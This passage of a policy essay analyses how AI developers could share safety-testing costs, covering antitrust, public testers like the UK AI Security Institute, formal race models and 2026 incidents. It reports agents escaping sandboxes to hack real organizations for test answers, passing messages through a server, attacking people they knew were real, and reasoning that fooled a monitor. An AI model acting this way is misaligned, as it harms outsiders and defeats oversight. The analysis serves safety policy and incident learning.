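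Some of the sharing protects the members' business. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also use the Forum to exchange information about rivals that copy their models by training on the models' answers. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. It also points to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure, whose members get exclusive access to a powerful model. Exclusive access gives companies a good reason to stay in a pool, but also an advantage over competitors outside it.

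### Whether competition law blocks safety cooperation

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). The two positions are compatible because agreeing to slow down restricts what customers can buy, while exchanging test results usually doesn't.

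Officials have mostly been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

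Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Another pointed out that a Supreme Court decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, developers can't count on good intentions to excuse an agreement that restricts output.

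In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies stated that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers this a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but doubts that it covers coordination on capabilities or release dates. Joint trials of a safety method fall between these two cases, because their results can reveal how a developer builds its models. Developers could reduce the risk by having a separate laboratory run the trials on older or purpose-built models, and by not discussing release plans.

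Competition law therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason developers haven't pooled the cost of safety trials, although legal uncertainty may make their lawyers cautious. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill. By early November the Senate had not begun debating its version of that bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Even if the exemption becomes law, it will cover only information sharing, so developers would still have to agree on who runs the trials and who pays for them.

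## Paying one public experimenter for the whole industry

When rival firms can't agree on who runs the trials and who pays, a government can appoint one body to run them at public expense and give everyone the results. The firms can still free-ride, but the trials no longer depend on them.

### What one experimenter achieves in the four-firm example

Suppose one of the four firms runs trials full-time, and the other three stay on the safe option until that firm succeeds. Without funding, the firm would stop when its belief fell to 1/3, after 0.69 units of time. The funder wants it to continue to the planner's threshold of 1/6, which it would reach after 1.61 units.

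Let *T* be the time at which the firm gives up if nothing has succeeded. The discount rate and the success rate are both 1, so e^(−*T*) is the value today of a permanent income of 1 starting at *T*, and also the chance that a good option has not yet succeeded by then. If the option is good, the firm earns 2 on average, but quitting without a success costs it an expected e^(−2*T*). If the option is bad, the firm earns nothing until *T* and 1 afterwards. At a starting belief of 1/2, its payoff is therefore

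(2 − e^(−2*T*) + e^(−*T*)) / 2.

This is 1.125 if the firm stops at 1/3 and 1.08 if it continues to 1/6, so the extra trials cost it 0.045. Each waiting firm earns an extra 1 from the moment of success, which gives it

1 + (1 − e^(−2*T*)) / 4.

A waiting firm's payoff rises from 1.19 to 1.24 when the trials continue to 1/6. The three waiting firms together gain 0.16, more than three times what the extra trials cost.

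A payment of 0.045 is therefore enough to get the extra trials done, but only if the firm has already accepted the role. If the firm can refuse and hope that the funder picks another, it would get 1.24 by waiting and only 1.08 by accepting, so it needs a payment of 0.16 to accept.

| | Four free-riding firms | One designated firm | Four firms under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping belief | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
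| Chance of finding a good option | 50% (in the limit) | 80% | 80% |
| Calendar time needed | unending | 1.61 | 0.40 |
| Average payoff per firm | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

The average of 1.20 comes from one firm at 1.08 and three at 1.24, before any payment. One experimenter runs as many trials as the planner would order but takes four times as long, and this delay lowers the average by 0.07. Paying one experimenter therefore recovers only about two fifths of the loss from free-riding.

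With a shadow cost of public funds of 0.25 and a payment of 0.16, the total gain net of public spending is 0.76. The matching subsidy in the earlier section yields 0.95 because it keeps all four firms experimenting for longer. A single experimenter therefore makes most sense where a funder can't check several firms' trials, where only one site can run them safely, or where no firm would run them even at half price.

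### A public laboratory or a paid firm

A firm is cheaper than a public laboratory because it earns money from the risky option while testing it, whereas the laboratory produces only knowledge. If a unit of the laboratory's trial time costs 1, the last trial is worth running when the four firms' expected gain of 4*p* covers that cost, so the laboratory should stop when the belief *p* falls to 1/4. If a shadow cost of 0.25 raises the cost to 1.25, it should stop at 0.31, only slightly below the 1/3 at which a lone firm would stop without payment.

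On the other hand, a laboratory has no product to protect and no reason to keep a success to itself. A paid firm learns details that never reach its report, and it may be slow to tell its competitors what worked. The funder also has to check that the firm really runs the trials, which is the problem of hidden effort discussed earlier. A laboratory seems worth its higher cost mainly for testing whether the firms' own products are safe.

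A public experimenter shouldn't choose trials simply by how hard firms lobby for them. Suppose an industry has four firms and is considering two tests, each costing 2. The first test is worth 3 to one firm and nothing to the others, while the second is worth 1 to each firm. The firm that benefits from the first test will lobby hard for it, although it would pay for the test itself if the government refused. No firm will pay for the second test, because each would gain only 1, even though the test is worth 4 in total. The public experimenter should therefore ask each applicant why nobody has already run the trial.

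### A trial no company had reason to run

In early 2020, doctors disagreed about whether steroids helped or harmed patients hospitalized with Covid-19. Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid whose patent expired long ago, so a company that proved its value would have earned almost nothing. Researchers at the University of Oxford included it in RECOVERY, a trial that began in March 2020 with a public grant of £2.1 million.

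The design kept costs low by having staff at 176 British hospitals enroll patients during ordinary care. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care, either alone or with one of several treatments. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on dexamethasone died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 patients on usual care alone. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit.

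The researchers announced the result in June, about three months after enrolling the first patient. They had stopped adding patients to the dexamethasone group when the trial's steering committee judged that they had enough for an answer. They also reported that hydroxychloroquine, which many hospitals were already using, did not reduce deaths.

RECOVERY is strong evidence that a single experimenter can work quickly. One team ran it under one protocol at 176 sites at once. But its speed also depended on a national health service and a rapid influx of patients, which few other public trials have. ALLHAT, an American public trial that compared a cheap diuretic with newer blood pressure drugs, took eight years, from 1994 to 2002.

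### A demonstration that disappointed

The US Department of Energy's attempt to demonstrate carbon capture at coal plants went much worse. Companies built or planned the plants, and the department paid part of the cost. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the department had spent $684 million on eight coal projects and that only one had started operating. That plant, Petra Nova in Texas, began capturing carbon dioxide around the start of 2017. It shut down in 2020, when low oil prices made it unprofitable to use the gas to extract oil, and restarted in 2023.

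The department spent $472 million defining and designing four plants that nobody built. A failed trial can still be worth its cost, but an unbuilt plant reveals little about whether the technology works. The spending was almost $300 million more than the department had planned for those stages, and the auditors found that it had bypassed its own cost controls at the direction of senior leadership.

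Firms left to themselves stop experimenting too early, but a public experimenter may be tempted to continue too long because its staff and sponsors lose a programme when it ends. In the four-firm example, suppose the designated firm keeps experimenting as its belief falls from 1/6 to 1/10. Valued when the belief reaches 1/6, the firm loses 0.26 from the extra work, while the other three gain only 0.17 in total. The funder should fix the stopping rule before the first trial and give the decision to people whose jobs don't depend on continuing.

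### Government bodies that test AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the nearest thing AI developers have to a shared public experimenter. The government set it up in November 2023 inside its science and technology department. The institute tests advanced models, often before release, and publishes much of what it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to demand access and relies on the developers' goodwill.

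That goodwill has turned out to depend on the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Access returned after 17 days. Even before the request, Anthropic had not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute or explained why, according to the Bloomberg reporting in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Testing before release depends on developers giving access, because nobody can buy an unreleased model the way a government can buy a car to crash-test.

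The institute's most striking results in 2026 concern cyberattacks. In April, it reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the new network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model had failed every time. The institute expects to test other developers' models later.

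Other developers can learn from this that they may need stronger containment before their own models reach a similar level. They learn little about which safeguards work, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. A follow-up to an August incident at the institute is more useful for that. In the incident, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted and created fake accounts to pressure a real person. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that when researchers later repeated the situation and told the model its target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. Developers who had planned to rely on such a warning now have a published reason to try something else.

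The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Developers can run similar tests before a public body sees the model, so some of the benefit spreads even when the institute lacks access to the model.

Its American counterpart does much less in public. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it, CBS News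 reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The centre still helps produce general guidance. It and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape an operator's controls during training or testing. These draw on the centre's experience running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre and the company Scale AI have also produced 600 chemistry questions to measure how models handle requests with both peaceful and harmful uses.

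Such guidance can save every developer some effort, but it doesn't replace published results on named models. But publishing everything would spoil the tests, because developers can train models on the questions until the scores no longer mean much. Scale's head of policy gave this reason for withholding the test data, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A public tester can publish the result, an outline of the method and the kinds of failure it found, while keeping the questions secret.

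### When the only experimenter stops or makes a mistake

The British institute's August incident also interrupted its own work. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs they used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Pausing was the right decision, but anyone relying on a single tester for these tests would have had to wait. Within weeks of the incident, the White House's request threatened the supply of models as well.

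An undetected mistake can be worse than a pause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the laboratory's trials are so badly set up that even a good option fails. The chance of finding a good option then falls from 80% to 64%. If the trials fail, firms that trust the laboratory will put the chance that the option is good at about 17%, when it should be 26%, and abandon an option still worth testing. If four laboratories split the same trial time and err independently, the chance of finding a good option is 71%. They also finish in a quarter of the time, so a funder who can afford a second laboratory should usually pay for one.

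### Keeping officials and sponsors at a distance

CAISSI shows the danger of political pressure. In the Associated Press story, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the government could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. More money would help, but other developers have little reason to trust a result if the office that released it could have suppressed it.

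A legislature can reduce this risk by giving the experimenter a budget for several years and a head with a fixed term. It can also require the experimenter to publish results by a set date without asking a minister or the tested company for approval. If a result must be delayed for security reasons, someone independent of the minister and the company should decide for how long. The legislature also needs to give an experimenter that tests developers' models a legal right of access, because a developer that can withdraw its model can use that threat to influence any finding.

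The waiting firms could fund the body through a compulsory levy, which would avoid the shadow cost of taxes. In the example, if each of the three pays 0.04 and the designated firm receives the 0.12, all four end up with 1.20. Firms must not be able to reduce their contributions after a bad result.

### Private trials and real use

In the four-firm example, firms cut back only a little on their own trials once the public pays for some, though critics may also expect a larger drop. Even if the designated firm is certain to continue until the belief falls to 1/6, another firm gains by running its own trials as long as the belief is above about 0.41. Below that it waits, but free-riding firms do very little there anyway, as the first section showed.

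The danger is greater when the public body tests products that firms would otherwise have tested carefully themselves. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that American developers have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. In the Associated Press story, a civil rights researcher asked what role that leaves for government testing. Government testing seems most useful for comparing models from different developers and checking for dangers that would fall on outsiders. Developers should still have to test their own models before handing them over, and to show their results, so that public tests don't become a free substitute for their own.

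Public tests may also differ from real use. The network in the December test had no human defenders or real users, and it lacked the cloud services most organizations rely on, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test could also understate the risk.

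How much this matters depends on who checks the result afterwards. Suppose a success in the laboratory carries over to real use only 70% of the time. The risky option then pays 1.4 on average against a safe income of 1, so firms will still try it and learn whether it works. But if the laboratory wrongly reports a failure, firms will drop the option, and nobody may discover the mistake. In a safety test, a wrongly reassuring result is the more dangerous error, because people may learn of it only when the product harms someone.

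A public experimenter should therefore spend part of its budget repeating surprising failures and checking reassuring results against incidents in real use. It will also have to keep replacing its tests. The British institute's simulated network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

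## Which remedies could work among competing AI developers

AI developers need to know how their models fail and which safeguards work. They build similar models and hire some of the same outside testers, so one developer's findings are often useful to the others.

A developer can look for answers by running a contained test, training a model or releasing one. A contained test burdens only the developer that runs it, so more of these tests help everyone. A model that can reach other people's computers may harm those people, and the sign test from the second section can then weigh against further trials. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that they had wrongly believed some of their tests were contained.

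### How one disclosure led to others

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

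OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, and within a day it found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests built by Irregular, an outside testing firm (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

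Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI's announcement had apparently set off a search that uncovered a second OpenAI failure eight days later. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular also told the other affected developers in late July.

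| Whose models | How the developer found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | Its own security alert on 19 July, then contact with Hugging Face | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July |
| Anthropic's, three incidents | A review begun on 23 July | Anthropic's announcement, 30 July |
| OpenAI's, in an Irregular test | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | OpenAI's announcement, 4 August |
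| Meta's, in an Irregular test | Notice from Irregular, late July | A press report, which Meta confirmed on 6 August |
| Google's, three breaches in Irregular tests | Notice from Irregular, late July | A press report, which Google confirmed by 18 September |
| Anthropic's, a fourth incident | Gathering records for an outside review in August | Anthropic's announcement, September |

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it also learned from OpenAI's account that it had to strengthen the sandbox itself, since a model might escape through a flaw nobody knew about. Anthropic used the published details to build a simulation based partly on the Hugging Face breach. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then placed it in the simulation, where it tried to break out and attack simulated companies. Anthropic's ordinary models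 did not misbehave to the same degree, which suggests that rewarding cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour.

On 26 August, OpenAI also reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Five days later, Anthropic asked its outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution. Anthropic may have arrived at this rule independently, but any developer can now apply it without repeating OpenAI's experience.

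Free-riding did little harm here, because reading about another developer's tests doesn't replace running your own. Take the test from the bounties section, which costs 1 and saves a firm 6 if it finds a flaw. At a 10% chance of finding one, the expected saving is only 0.6, so no firm runs the test. If a rival's disclosure raises the chance to 30%, the expected saving rises to 1.8, and every firm has reason to run it. Developers have more to gain from waiting when the work is research on a new safeguard, because they can copy the safeguard once it works.

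### What stayed private

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a training run were on the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this around the same time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using a software server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, they could have started checking eight weeks sooner.

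Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the early warnings. Other developers know about those warnings because OpenAI disclosed them, but no outsider has examined why nobody acted on them.

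By staying silent, Google withheld a different kind of knowledge from other developers. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked and its Gemini model had stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but carried on. Rivals would gain a lot from knowing why Gemini stopped, if it wasn't luck. An Anthropic research model also stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

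Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm timed its report to follow its customers' public statements. It puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but, as The Record points out, gives no total. Even a rate that low can add up to a substantial risk over many runs. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006. If runs were independent, 10,000 runs at that rate would carry about a one in three chance of at least one attack on a real organization.

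Early disclosures can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Its first search had also missed an incident from January. A second search covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Requiring a complete account from the start would have avoided these errors but delayed the warning to everyone else. Requiring a quick notice and a fuller report later seems better.

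Rep. Casar's office argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The criticism is fair, and it is also the strongest evidence that OpenAI's disclosure was valuable.

### What the formal models assume

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model how fast society should adopt a technology that makes every industry using it more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster. Some industries can't easily switch back once they have adopted it. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that the technology is safe. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually slow at first and then faster. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. Firms that don't bear all the damage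 adopt too soon.

In their main model, confidence grows at the same rate no matter how many firms adopt. Gans drops this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If people discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and earlier adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it.

The best release policy depends on how society can learn whether a system is safe. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being harmful, and would bring a benefit of 1 a year if safe and a loss of 6 a year if harmful. Releasing it to everyone would bring an average loss of 0.4 a year. If a year's wait would show whether the system is safe, society should wait, and can then expect a benefit of 0.8 in the second year. If only use would show this, society should release the system to a tenth of users first. The expected loss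 is then 0.04 in the first year, and the expected benefit in the second year is still 0.8. If those users can't switch back, the expected loss rises to 0.16.

A contained test that gave the same answer at lower cost would be better still, but it may not give the same answer. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident involving its Mythos 5 model, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave in the real world. Irregular similarly defends internet access in some tests because real attackers use the internet. A public release might not have revealed the problem either, because Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

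Neither paper models developers waiting for one another's results or racing one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The fastest team wins, and the probability that it avoids a disaster is its own *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

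Suppose the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the nearest rival would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. The rival would rather lose as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete hostility (*e* = 1), it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%.

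This model leaves out learning about safety, but we can add a method that gives the same protection for half the loss of speed. Under complete hostility, the method lets a leader double its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The leader gets this gain whether or not it shares the method, so the race gives it no reason to share. If the trailing team discovers the method and keeps it secret, the leader stays at 0.2 instead of reaching 0.4. Results that help the second team catch up make the race more dangerous. If they halve the lead, the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. A funder should therefore look for trials that reduce the speed lost to safety without revealing how to build a more capable AI.

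### Whether developers could hold one another to a slower pace

If racing makes developers skimp on safety, they could agree to slow down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support work on ways to do this, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted tools for a future slowdown, which they said the world lacks. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", does not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that each developer might prefer that all slow down, but none can risk doing it alone.

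In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would first bring in outside evaluators and then coordinate their pace, and governments would eventually cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

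All these pledges depend on whether other developers would notice a breach soon enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose each developer earns 3 a month while everyone holds back. One that secretly races earns 4 until the others find out, after which they all race and each earns 2. If the competition will last another 24 months, cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than 12. With six months left, it only has to stay hidden for more than three. Close to the expected finish, no detection is fast enough, so a pledge is weakest when the most is at stake. And if a cheater's head start lets it keep earning 3 after the others find out, cheating is profitable however soon they do.

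Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model, but not what it is training. Embedded evaluators could see this if they had enough access. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents comes close to providing that access, since METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. An evaluator confined to one week of records, as METR and Redwood were at OpenAI, could not tell whether a developer was keeping a promise about its pace.

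Today, a developer that breaks its word risks losing its reputation and its staff's loyalty, and perhaps facing stricter regulation. The other developers could also threaten to resume racing if it does. This threat is more credible than the threat to stop trials discussed in the earlier section, because each developer wants to race anyway. But carrying it out would also harm people outside the industry.

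Some developers have slowed down for their own reasons. OpenAI halted development for two weeks, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and had already moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in the spring. These pauses cost money, which makes them more convincing than a signed pledge. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

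*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It sets out four versions, from voluntary to legally required. In one, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. Bad results would be harder to hide than if developers tested themselves, but developers whose models passed would also have to stop. Relying on one tester is another weakness. In Irregular's case, one tester's mistake exposed models from four developers.

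A law would bind even developers that refuse to join an agreement. In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for an agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But The Business Times lists President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the opponents of new regulation. Meta has to be part of any agreement on pace, so its opposition matters more than how many others sign.

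### Comparing the remedies

The verdicts in the table are judgments, based on the evidence so far, of how well each remedy would help developers learn about safety from one another. The confidence in brackets applies to the verdict.

| Remedy | Condition it needs | Do AI developers meet it? | Likely failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enforced agreement | Fast detection and a costly breach | Not yet | Secret racing | Weak without outside inspection (moderate) |
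| Contract with bonus and deadline | A clear success and a firm end date | Only for narrow tasks | The funder stops good research too soon | Useful for specific tools (moderate) |
| Matching subsidy | Verified, contained trials with shared results | They could, with inspection | Paying rich companies for work they would do anyway | Best for outside researchers and repeat trials (moderate) |
| Prize | A test that can recognize a working safeguard | Rarely | Models that behave well only in the test | Limited for now (moderate) |
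| Failure bounty | Protection for testers, and findings that reach rivals | Partly | Secrecy terms keep the flaw with one company | Good for specific flaws (high) |
| Publication duty | Coverage of near misses and failed methods | No, laws focus on serious harm | Developers avoid looking | Promising with a duty to look (moderate) |
| Withheld information | Many users who each choose once | No | Leaks, and developers that wait | Unsuitable (high) |
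| Exclusive data rights | Approval that depends on trial data | No | Rivals can't rely on proven safety evidence | Unsuitable at present (high) |
| Consortium | Shared costs and checks on members' work | They share information, not costs | A common mistake, or limits on competition | Worth trying for containment and monitoring (moderate) |
| Public experimenter | Secure facilities, independence and a right of access | Partly | Loss of access | Worth funding more than one (moderate) |

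The case for a publication duty rests on the summer's events. One announcement led other companies to search, and within about a week several developers knew of a fault that had gone unnoticed for months. But companies might not search as hard if they had to publish whatever they found. In the example above, a review with a 30% chance of finding a flaw has an expected saving of 1.8. If bad publicity from publishing the flaw would cost the company 5, the expected gain falls to 0.3, less than the review's cost of 1. A duty to publish should therefore come with a duty to search past records at set intervals. Legislators could also require outside testers to warn every customer affected by the same fault. Irregular did this quickly without such a rule, but another tester might hold back for fear of losing a customer.

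A consortium looks attractive because developers are paying for similar test environments and making similar mistakes in them. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests before a release, which leaves little time to look for open connections. Developers could jointly pay for a secure facility and, before each test, let a model try to escape from it, as Anthropic now asks its testers to do. Both Irregular and OpenAI have announced plans for common standards. But consortium members would still be competing, so they would have reason to keep their best safeguards to themselves, and a fault in the shared facility would affect them all. They should have a second team, paid separately, try to break the facility's defences.

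The accident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August gives some support to public testing, because the institute caught it quickly. The test began on 25 July, according to OpenAI. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had missed their incidents for months. This is only one comparison, and the institute may have been watching the connection more closely because it had turned on internet access deliberately. The larger doubt is still whether public testers would have access to models.

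Large developers have money, so a subsidy would mostly pay for trials they would have run anyway. Anthropic trained its deliberately flawed model without a subsidy. A funder could do more by paying outside researchers to repeat that experiment on other developers' models, because nobody yet knows whether the result depends on how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic has less reason to pay for that, and its rivals may prefer to wait for someone else to do it. The funder would need access to those models and would have to inspect the containment before paying.

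A prize could target the behaviour in Anthropic's simulation, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. A funder could reward the first method that gets the rate below 5% on hidden versions of the test, but a model may learn to recognize such tests and behave well only during them. Safeguards outside the model are easier to judge. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A prize could go to a monitor that such reasoning can't mislead, and every developer could use it.
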